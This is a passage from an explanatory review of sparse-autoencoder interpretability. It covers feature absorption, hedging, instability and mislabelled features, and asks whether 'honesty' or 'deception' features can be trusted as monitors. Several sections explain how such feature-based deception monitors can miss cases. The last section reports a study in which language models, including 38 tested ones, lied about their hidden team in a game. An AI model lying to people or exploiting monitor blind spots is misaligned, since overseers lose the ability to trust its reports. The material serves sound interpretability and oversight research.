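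Their main example comes from Google's Gemma 2 2B. One feature is active on most words that begin with "S", so "starts with S" seems a good label. But it is not active on "short", although the model can identify that word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" itself is active instead. To test whether this feature carried the missing information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction for "starts with S" from correctly labelled words. The "short" feature points only slightly in that direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting it to zero weakened the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the "S" direction from the feature, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

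A short calculation shows why training produces such gaps. Let the unit vector $\mathbf{h}$ stand for honesty and the unit vector $\mathbf{m}$, perpendicular to it, for admitting one's own mistake. Assume for now that every such admission is honest. The activation vector is then $\mathbf{h}$ for other honest passages and $\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{m}$ for admissions. An SAE can write the second vector in two ways:

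$$\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{m} \;=\; 1\cdot\mathbf{h}+1\cdot\mathbf{m} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{m}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstruct the input exactly. All three directions have length 1, so the sparsity penalty is the sum of the activations. The penalty is $1+1=2$ with two features and $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$ with one feature that points along their sum.

| Passage | Dictionary | "Honesty" | "Admitting a mistake" | Penalty |
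|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no mistake involved | Separate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest, no mistake involved | Absorbed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Admission of a mistake | Separate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Admission of a mistake | Absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The absorbed dictionary never has a higher training loss, and its loss is lower whenever somebody admits a mistake, so training favours an "honesty" feature that does not activate on those admissions.

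Training can also get there gradually. Chanin and colleagues describe the intermediate stages with a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption). In the notation used for the encoder and the feature directions earlier, and without the constant terms, they set

$$\mathbf{w}_1=\mathbf{h}-\delta\mathbf{m},\quad \mathbf{d}_1=\mathbf{h},\qquad \mathbf{w}_2=\mathbf{m},\quad \mathbf{d}_2=\mathbf{m}+\delta\mathbf{h}$$

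On an admission, the "honesty" feature has activation $1-\delta$ and the other has activation 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{m}+\delta\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{m}$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The penalty is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

The penalty falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for a penalty that ignores the length of the directions, an omission that makes the reduction look larger (from 2 to 1). At $\delta=1$ the template for "honesty" is $\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{m}$, or roughly "honest, and not an admission of a mistake".

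Not every admission is honest. People confess to protect someone else, and a model may apologise for an answer that was right. Chanin and colleagues tested a looser link in a toy model, where the narrow feature occurred with the broad one 95% of the time and alone otherwise, and found partial absorption. In their sample of activations, the broad feature's activation was 1.00 when it occurred alone but 0.67 when the narrow one was also present. Absorption also became partial when they let the strength of the broad feature vary.

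They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the broad feature is completely off and a single other feature has clearly replaced it. Absorption also occurs in SAEs that have no sparsity penalty and instead keep a fixed number of features active, because describing a passage with one feature instead of two leaves room for another.

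Spelling suits research on absorption because the words that start with "S" are easy to list. Absorption is harder to detect in a moral feature, since nobody can list all honest statements as exactly. It may also matter more for moral features, and Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where users need to know that a feature covers every instance. The same arithmetic applies to a broad "deception" feature with narrower ones for flattery, bluffing or forged documents. A monitor that tracked only the broad feature could miss the kinds of deception common enough to have their own features.

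Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for gaps without a list of cases. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, but not the feature's label, and had it write ten similar passages. They measured sensitivity as the share of these new passages that activated the feature. In a Gemma dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

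Most well-labelled features therefore did well on this test. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that stop firing when a passage is cut to about 20 tokens, which removed about four fifths of their sample. A feature that tracks whether a speaker is lying would probably need more than 20 tokens of context. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger, as one would expect if absorption is part of the cause.

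### Weak activity and mixed features

A feature that seems to have one meaning when strongly active can have several when weakly active. For example, the transit infrastructure feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, but also responds weakly to instructions telling mechanics which through-holes to use. Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations. A weak activation may reflect low confidence, or mark a related idea instead of a central example. It may also come from interference from features with similar directions, or from an imperfect dictionary. Or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only when the feature is weakly active.

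The researchers aren't too worried that weak activations are less specific, because strong activations have the most effect on the model's output. Rounding the weakest activations down to zero can also make features more specific without much loss in reconstruction. This is a fair defence of the bridge feature, but partial absorption complicates it for moral labels. An admission of a mistake is a central case of honesty but might activate an "honesty" feature only weakly, in which case discarding weak activations would remove good examples along with the noise. Saying that a "deception" feature "was active" during an answer means little without the strength of the activation and a sample of other passages that activate the feature equally strongly.

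Some of the mixing comes from the reconstruction term in the loss. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied dictionaries too small to give each concept its own feature. They trained an SAE with a single feature on data made from two directions, where the narrow one occurred only together with the broad one, in a fifth of cases. The learned direction was mostly the broad one, with about a quarter as much of the narrow one mixed in, which they call feature hedging.

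This happens because squared error weights one large error more heavily than several small ones. If the feature leaves out the narrow direction, the squared error is 1 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.20. If it always includes a fifth of the narrow direction, the squared error is $0.8^2=0.64$ in a fifth of cases and $0.2^2=0.04$ in the rest, which averages 0.16.

Concepts that merely tend to occur together can also mix. If honest statements in the training text were often solemn and the dictionary had no feature for solemnity, an "honesty" feature could pick up some of the solemnity direction and activate weakly on a solemn lie. In the toy experiments, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented this mixing. It did not help with concepts that tend to exclude each other, where the feature learned a negative amount of the second concept. If honesty and praise tended to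 exclude each other, sincere praise would activate "honesty" less than it should.

Increasing a dictionary's size reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. The 2025 study measured hedging in dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features and found that it fell a great deal with size but never reached zero, so no size seems to avoid both problems.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

These distortions might matter less if every dictionary had them in the same places. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the directions matched as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the two templates and the two output directions each had a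 cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared only 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the two researchers trained nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. The researchers explain that the loss has many local optima, meaning dictionaries that no small change would improve, and that the starting values affect which one training reaches.

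A feature with a good label may not appear in a second dictionary. One feature, labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a label score of 0.87, but its closest match in the other dictionary was active on single characters inside longer words. On average, shared features had better labels, though many unshared ones were also easy to interpret.

SAEs trained with the kind of penalty that Templeton and colleagues used were more stable across seeds than other types, and earlier studies had reported over 90% overlap for small dictionaries of that type. This is somewhat reassuring about the moral features of Claude 3 Sonnet, but its dictionaries are far larger, which is a reason to expect less overlap. Templeton and colleagues trained one dictionary of each size, so their results don't show whether "openness and honesty" would reappear with another seed.

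The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference. But in one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. In one loosely matched pair, the feature from the SAE trained on less data was about cancer and other medical topics, while the reference feature was about mathematical expressions and code. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that any particular feature is reproducible.

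Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could provide a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether reconstruction improved. For GPT-2, a dictionary of 768 features entirely missed 657 of the 1,536 features in a larger one, having no close counterpart for them. One of the missed features was for the phrase "make sure".

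To test whether features are indivisible, researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This meta-SAE described each of 49,152 features as a combination of about four simpler parts. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts of a feature for the Android operating system included Californian cities. These descriptions are approximate, since the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. But when GPT-4o mini was given the labels of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

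A feature such as "sycophantic praise" might split in the same way, perhaps into compliments, deference, rulers and dialogue from scripts. The accuracy of the label would depend heavily on whether insincerity was one of the parts. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small models and are unsure whether canonical features exist. They advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. This is sensible for practical work such as steering, but a researcher's choice of size then partly determines whether a model "has" a feature for honesty.

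### Nested dictionaries and stable groups

Defenders of SAEs can reply that better training removes some of these faults. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested dictionaries, where each larger dictionary contains the smaller ones. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every level.

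This discourages absorption. Suppose that "honesty" is in the innermost dictionary and "admitting a mistake" is not. If "honesty" is inactive on an admission, the innermost dictionary reconstructs none of $\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{m}$ and has a squared error of 2. If it is active, only $\mathbf{m}$ is missing and the error is 1. Training penalizes the larger error, so broad features tend to stay active where narrower ones also apply.

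On the first-letter test, with about 40 features active per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same kind. The nested SAE needed one feature per letter on average, while the standard one needed three. However, the nested SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption results from short-sighted training objectives and is not a fundamental limit.

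The figures support them on absorption, at least for spelling. But the inner dictionaries are small, so hedging affects them more, and *Feature Hedging* describes the design as trading absorption for hedging. Adjusting the weight of each level gave a better balance between the two but removed neither. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee the same features from one run to the next.

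Groups of features may be stable even when single ones aren't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in general directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly but gave inconsistent results for the other 20. Each run captured the information in the plane but divided it into features differently. Ghosh and colleagues report that unstable features in real SAEs also fall into small shared subspaces, and that they contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that often fewer than half of features recur across seeds, while broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent.

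Different training runs could divide the same moral concept differently. One run might divide a region into "honesty" and "tact", and another into "bluntness" and "white lies". Measuring activity across the whole region would then be more reliable than measuring any one feature, but the region would need a vaguer name, perhaps "how openly people speak". That name describes the topic reasonably well, but it covers both honest speakers and liars.

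### What one feature can show about a motive

If a model admits an error while its "honesty" feature is inactive, honesty may still have played a part in the admission. A feature for admissions may have absorbed that case, or the feature labeled "honesty" may cover only part of the concept, such as oaths. The relevant information may also lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

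Inferring a motive from an active feature is no safer. The feature may be weakly active because of a correlated concept such as solemnity. An SAE trained with a different seed might not have the feature, although the model and its answer would be the same, so a motive that depends on the seed can't be a fact about the model.

Switching the feature off is a better test, but absorption can mislead here too. Setting "starts with S" to zero has no effect on the word "short" because the feature is already inactive there, even though the model does use the first letter. Similarly, an admission of error could survive the removal of "honesty" because the feature for admissions supplies the honesty direction. The fuller test by Chanin and colleagues could show whether this is happening. A researcher would switch off the feature for admissions, then repeat the test after removing the honesty direction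 from that feature. If only the first version prevented the admission, the admission would depend on the honesty component. The researcher would need an independent estimate of the honesty direction, from a probe trained on statements that people had sorted into honest and dishonest.

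## Experiments on whether features fire where their labels say

Experiments on ordinary concepts give clearer evidence of how reliable labels are than experiments on moral ones, because people seldom disagree about whether a sentence mentions coffee but can disagree about whether a blunt remark is honest or merely rude. The same procedures produce the labels "coffee" and "honesty", so faults found in "coffee" labels probably affect "honesty" labels too, where they are harder to spot.

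### Accurate labels for untrained models

If a good label score shows that a feature reflects something a model has learned, features from a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the Pythia family of research models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on several randomized versions. One version replaced every weight with a random number. Another kept the trained values of the vectors that represent each token at the input and output, and randomized everything else. A third was the model before its first training step. All the randomized versions predict text very poorly.

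Heap and colleagues also included a control in which labelling should fail. They ran the trained model on random noise, generating new noise each time a word occurred, so a word such as "coffee" never produced the same input twice.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for noise stayed near chance. For the smallest models, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues also found that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

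A random network can produce features with accurate labels because its input is still text. The network turns each occurrence of "coffee" into a similar vector, and an SAE can learn a feature for that vector. The label "the word coffee" is then correct, although the network has learned nothing about coffee. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. The spread is only a rough sign of abstractness, since meaningless features from the noise control also had a wide spread.

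These results show that a high average score for a dictionary is poor evidence that its features reflect anything the model has learned. A feature that responded only to the word "honest" could score well even in a network that can't write a sentence. The results don't show that SAE features from trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim this.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. Labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. One of the labels in the partly random SAEs was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

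Features in this version could still learn a great deal from training. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it could end up as 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction would then be 0.6, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter version used fixed random values for the encoder's templates, which largely determine the passages that activate each feature. About 30% of its features still had labels that scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. With tens of thousands of random templates, some will match a recognisable group of passages by luck.

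Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that randomising the language model shows how much of a score comes from the text alone, while randomising the SAE shows how much comes from having a very large set of features to choose from. Better metrics might separate these cases. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares several metrics on an image model. Scores on two metrics that match features with annotated concepts fell sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, but the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on another metric. A similar check on moral features would need many passages that people had already sorted into honest and dishonest.

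### Coffee, coffins and morals

Average scores also don't show what individual features do. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's results for Claude 3 Sonnet on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used published SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" mostly matched its label. It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese, but missed some specialist words, such as "ristretto" and "portafilter". Ronge and colleagues also wrote sentences with four degrees of relevance to coffee, based on the scale used by Templeton and colleagues, and the feature's activation rose with each degree.

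Some of the more abstract features also did well. One labeled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" was strongly active on words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and less so on "ache" and "heart". When Ronge and colleagues raised its activation, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story. Of their successes, this label is the closest to a moral one. But the activations they describe are all on the vocabulary of sadness, so they support the reading that the feature tracks sadness as a topic. They don't show whether it would also be active on a sad scene told without such words, such as a man setting the table for two after his wife's death.

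Other labels failed in ways that readers could not have guessed from the label. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was active on "coffee shop" and also on "coffin". It appears to track the token "coff", which begins both words. Ronge and colleagues then reduced the feature's activation and had the model continue a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The normal model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model avoided that word but kept the meaning, using words such as "casket".

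A feature labelled for the word "Morocco" and related concepts was active on "mor" in general, including in "morsel" and "morals". A third feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", responded just as readily to the exposure of a photograph.

The labels were probably wrong because of the passages they were based on. "Coffee" is a far more common word than "coffin", so a sample of text on which the "coff" feature is active will be mostly about coffee. A label based on such a sample can fit nearly every passage in it and still be wrong about the feature. Kim and colleagues sort failures by whether the label or the feature is at fault, and would presumably count this one as "missed syntax", a fault of the label. The feature behaves quite regularly, and "words that contain the token coff" would describe it well. Ronge and colleagues conclude, more harshly,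 that such features undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. A better label would correct the description, but the feature would still not be a coffee detector.

The same mistake could lead a researcher to give the Morocco feature a moral label. A researcher looking for features that are more active on essays about morals than on other text could well find this one, and if they looked only at those essays, "morality" would seem a fair label.

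Layer 18 contains five features whose labels mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for café culture, and measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. If the labels captured real differences, each feature would respond to its own list more strongly than the other four do. The figures below use their rescaled measure.

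| Words chosen to fit the label | Response of the feature with that label | Strongest response among the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 |
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 1.81 |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 2.50 |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 |

The right feature came first for two of the five lists, compared with an average of one for guessing. The café label seems to carry some information, but the feature for coffee's "cultural significance" responded to its own list only about a quarter as strongly as the general coffee feature did. Larger dictionaries are supposed to split broad concepts into narrower ones, and these labels read as if that had happened. Kim and colleagues use the term "incoherent splitting" for cases where two features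 divide a concept at no sensible boundary. If a dictionary had separate features for "honesty", "candour" and "openness", testing them on a few dozen well-chosen phrases could help to show whether they divided the concept sensibly.

The drinks feature was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". It seems to respond to phrases that introduce drinks rather than to the drinks named in its label. Similarly, a feature labelled "honesty" could respond to "to tell you the truth" regardless of what comes next.

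Some features were active on almost every token. One with a label about climate change was active on 97% of tokens, and another, labeled "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings", was active on 94%. An auditor who searched a dictionary's labels for "accountability" could find that second feature active in practically every answer, whatever its topic.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples rather than sampling at random. They say they lacked the resources for even a representative study, so their results can't be used to estimate how many labels fail. They argue that a few easily found failures should already worry anyone who wants to use the method where safety depends on it. This is a good reason to test a feature before relying on it, but a weaker argument against SAEs in general, because several features in the study behaved as their labels suggested.

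### When a feature stays silent

The coffin feature is active where it shouldn't be, but features can also have low sensitivity, meaning they are inactive where they should be active. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity using new passages that a language model wrote to imitate each feature's known examples. The correlation between sensitivity and label score was only 0.24, so label scores weakly predict how many cases a feature misses.

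Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries with a million. The average feature in the larger dictionaries failed to activate on about one in seven of the new passages. Tian and colleagues saw the same decline with size in all seven types of SAE in a second collection, including the nested kind that Bussmann and colleagues designed to reduce absorption. When Tian and colleagues also gave the writing model an automatic label in early trials, its texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

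The new passages in this test stay fairly close to the originals, since the writing model imitates them. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, changed the text much more while keeping its meaning. The study uses 300 sentences from news, children's texts and travel guides, in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other letter by letter, so two versions of a sentence can have identical words and differ only in script. A language model also paraphrased every sentence, and native speakers checked the results.

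Karne first compared the features active in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, on English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, which share no words, grammar or letters. Averaged over the model's layers, 39% of the features active on either sentence in a pair were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. This is good evidence that some features track meaning rather than just particular words.

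To test the labels, Karne took features that were active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "diseases and conditions". These features should be active on every version of the sentence. The table shows the share of cases in which they were not.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
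| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, near the end of the model, features failed to fire on Serbian sentences about four times as often as on English paraphrases (30.1% on average, against 7.3%). They missed text in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin script. Labels from a second labelling model gave nearly the same ratio.

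The comparison between languages favours English and Russian, because Karne selected features that were active in those two languages. Features selected this way will usually do somewhat worse in other languages, so Karne treats the gaps as upper bounds. The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither played a part in the selection. The study also looks only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active on an athlete's name but not on the last token would count as a miss. In some of these cases, a more general feature may have been active instead.

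Karne suggests that features are least reliable on the kinds of text that were rarest in training. In a large public collection of web text, 40% to 45% of pages are mainly in English, 6% to 7% in Russian, and less than 0.3% in Serbian. This order fits the results, but the study did not test the explanation directly.

A label such as "Olympic athletes" doesn't show any of this. Karne gives the hypothetical example of a feature labelled "deception" that works in English, less well in Russian and worse still in Serbian Cyrillic. A monitor that relied on it would miss deception in one language that it would catch in another. The mechanism doesn't depend on the topic, and a moral feature might do even worse than one for Olympic athletes, because the conventions for polite evasion and confession differ between languages, while an Olympic athlete is much the same everywhere.

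A feature's label determines which changes to the text it should keep firing through. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature for a particular word need not keep firing when that word is replaced, while a grammatical feature should keep firing when the vocabulary changes but the grammar stays the same. A feature labeled "references to coffee" falls somewhere in between. One labeled "honesty" should keep firing across very different wordings, because people can be honest in any words.

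### Candidate features for reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest template for a test of moral features, because reasoning resembles honesty. Each is something a speaker does, can take countless forms and has typical phrases. A model that works through a problem step by step often writes "wait", "let's break this down" or "therefore", much as honest people in fiction often say "I must confess".

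Earlier researchers had found "reasoning features" by contrastive selection, which means choosing features because they differ in activity between two sets of texts. Ma and colleagues started in the same way. They took 1,000 texts with worked reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

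$$d_i=\frac{\bar a_i^{\,R}-\bar a_i^{\,N}}{s_i}$$

Here $\bar a_i^{\,R}$ and $\bar a_i^{\,N}$ are the averages for feature $i$ over the reasoning texts and the other texts, and $s_i$ is the typical spread within the two groups. A value of 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.8 as a large one. The 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates. Ma and colleagues did this in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. In the main configurations, the candidates' values averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text well.

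They then found the words that activated each candidate feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Adding a few words doesn't turn a passage into reasoning, so a feature for reasoning should hardly respond. But between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration, became significantly more active.

Those percentages include small effects. In the configuration with the lowest figure, 45 candidates reacted, 23 with a large effect, 6 with a medium one and 16 with a small one. Across the 14 main configurations, 23% to 66% of candidates showed a large effect. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting words and classified each feature by its strongest reaction, which makes a reaction easier to find. Still, a large share of the candidates responded strongly to a few words without any reasoning around them.

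A second test covered candidates that did not react, up to 20 from each main configuration and 248 in all. Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked at the passages that activated a feature and guessed what pattern the feature detected. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and it counted if the feature reached at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of a strongly activating passage that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, and it counted if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three of each kind.

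Gemini classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. Many responded to phrases announcing a plan, such as "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of textbook problems, such as "We are given". Each was active on text in that style even when the text contained no reasoning, and inactive when the same reasoning was written in another style.

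The second test is severe, because a feature that matched its label on nearly all ordinary passages could still fail if a capable model had ten attempts to find a counterexample. The test shows that counterexamples exist but not how common they are. Running the same procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would help. If that feature also failed, a result of zero out of 248 would be weaker evidence about reasoning. The word-insertion test is easier to interpret, because it compares the same passages with and without a few extra words.

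Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. A feature might respond partly to telltale words and partly to reasoning, or many features together might carry information about reasoning that none of them carries alone.

### Why sparsity favours telltale words

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might pick up the phrases that go with a behaviour and miss the behaviour itself. They describe the activation vector of a reasoning passage as a sum of two parts:

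$$\mathbf{x}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ stands for a cue that all such passages share, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies between passages, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps, and $b$ sets its strength. This vector is random and spreads evenly over many other directions, with an average squared length of 1.

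Suppose that the SAE already has an ideal dictionary, with one feature for each of these perpendicular directions. If the vector has a component $c$ along some direction, the best activation $z$ for that feature minimises

$$(c-z)^2+\lambda\,|z|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The solution moves $c$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than $\lambda/2$. One large component therefore shrinks modestly, while many small ones become zero.

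As an invented example, suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so the cue and the varying part start out equally strong, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The cue's component shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared length. If the varying part spreads over 10 directions, its components are typically about 0.3, and about 32% of its squared length survives on average. If it spreads over 100 directions, the typical component is 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.2. Only about 1% of its squared length then survives, so the SAE represents almost nothing except the cue.

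This loss occurs even with an ideal dictionary and doesn't involve one feature replacing another. In absorption, by contrast, a narrower feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active.

Sparse coding keeps what the passages share and drops what varies, and Ma and colleagues assume that the shared part is a word or a similar cue. But if a language model represented every honest statement with the help of one direction for honesty, an SAE could keep that direction just as easily as a direction for "I must confess". Ma and colleagues present their sparse coding model as a simplified motivation for their experiments, which seems appropriate, because only experiments can show whether the shared part is a phrase or a concept.

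### What the same test could look like for "honesty"

The test could be adapted to honesty as follows. This proposal is based on Ma and colleagues' criteria, but they did not run the experiment.

Researchers would begin with pairs of short stories in which a character speaks honestly in one version and dishonestly in the other. Each story would have to make clear what the character knows, and the two versions would match in subject, length and style. A feature that was clearly more active on the honest versions would be a candidate. Researchers could also include any feature already labeled "honesty".

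They would then insert the candidate's favourite words, perhaps "honestly", "truth" and "admit", into recipes and weather reports. A candidate that became active there would be a detector of honesty words. The remaining candidates would face harder texts, on which a feature for the vocabulary of honesty and a feature for honest speakers should behave differently:

| Text | Feature for honesty words | Feature for honest speakers |
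|---|---|---|
| A recipe with "honestly" and "the truth" inserted | Active | Inactive |
| A dealer who has just fitted a used engine says "To be perfectly honest, the engine is new" | Active | Inactive |
| A girl who has just broken a vase says "That was me" | Inactive | Active |
| A clerk who has just emptied the till says "I never touched the money" | Inactive | Inactive |
| A clerk who saw someone else empty the till says "I never touched the money" | Inactive | Active |

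The last two rows go beyond the tests that Ma and colleagues used. The clerk's words are identical in both, so no cue within the sentence can explain a difference in activation. The earlier part of the story still could, for instance if stories about theft made the feature less active. Researchers could control for this with another pair of stories in which both clerks say "I took the money", so that the thief is now the honest one. If the feature responds to honest speakers rather than innocent people, its response should reverse.

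Paraphrases would test for the opposite failure, in which the feature stays inactive on text that fits its label. A writer would retell honest confessions without the words that most strongly activate the candidate feature, and translators would produce versions in several languages and scripts, as Karne did. A drop in activity would show where the feature stops working. The choice of tokens to measure would also matter, since a feature might respond to honesty at the end of a sentence or only once the next one begins.

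Every speaker in these stories is a character, so a feature that passed would merit the label only for depictions of honesty. Testing whether the label also applies to the model's own conduct would require cases in which the model's own statements contradict information it has.

The researchers should decide in advance how many failures to accept, because a determined writer can probably find a few counterexamples to any feature. They should report each candidate's accuracy on ordinary stories separately from its accuracy on texts designed to fool it. They should also run an equivalent test on features for plain subjects, such as coffee or the Golden Gate Bridge. If those features passed and every candidate for honesty failed, the problem would more likely be the candidates than the test.

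## Features labelled as deception or honesty, tested on models that lie

To test whether features track a model's own conduct, several groups have given models a reason to lie, or simply told them to.

### A game that rewards lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to hidden teams. The model receives the rules and an invented record of earlier rounds. It is the secret leader of the Fascists and wins if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, two players ask it directly which party it belongs to. The prompt opens by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but the model is told that nobody enforces this.

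All 38 models tested lied at least once, typically by claiming to be a Liberal. The six models that played a non-political version, with snails and slugs, all lied too. But Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials, and in a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted that it was aligned with the Liars. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, which is too few to compare models.

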